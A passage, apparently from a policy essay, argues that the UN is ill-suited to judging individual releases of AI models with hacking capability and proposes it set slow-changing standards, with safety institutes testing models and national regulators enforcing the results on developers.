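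Even if governments meet the deadline, people will probably be able to download hacking models as strong as today's best before the framework exists. The UN is therefore ill-suited to judging individual releases. It could settle questions whose answers change slowly, such as whose defences a threshold should assume, what help developers owe the least protected countries, and which countries have a say. The institutes could then test each model against the resulting standard, and national regulators could enforce the result on developers in their territory. Enforcement against the largest developers would require the cooperation of the American and Chinese governments.
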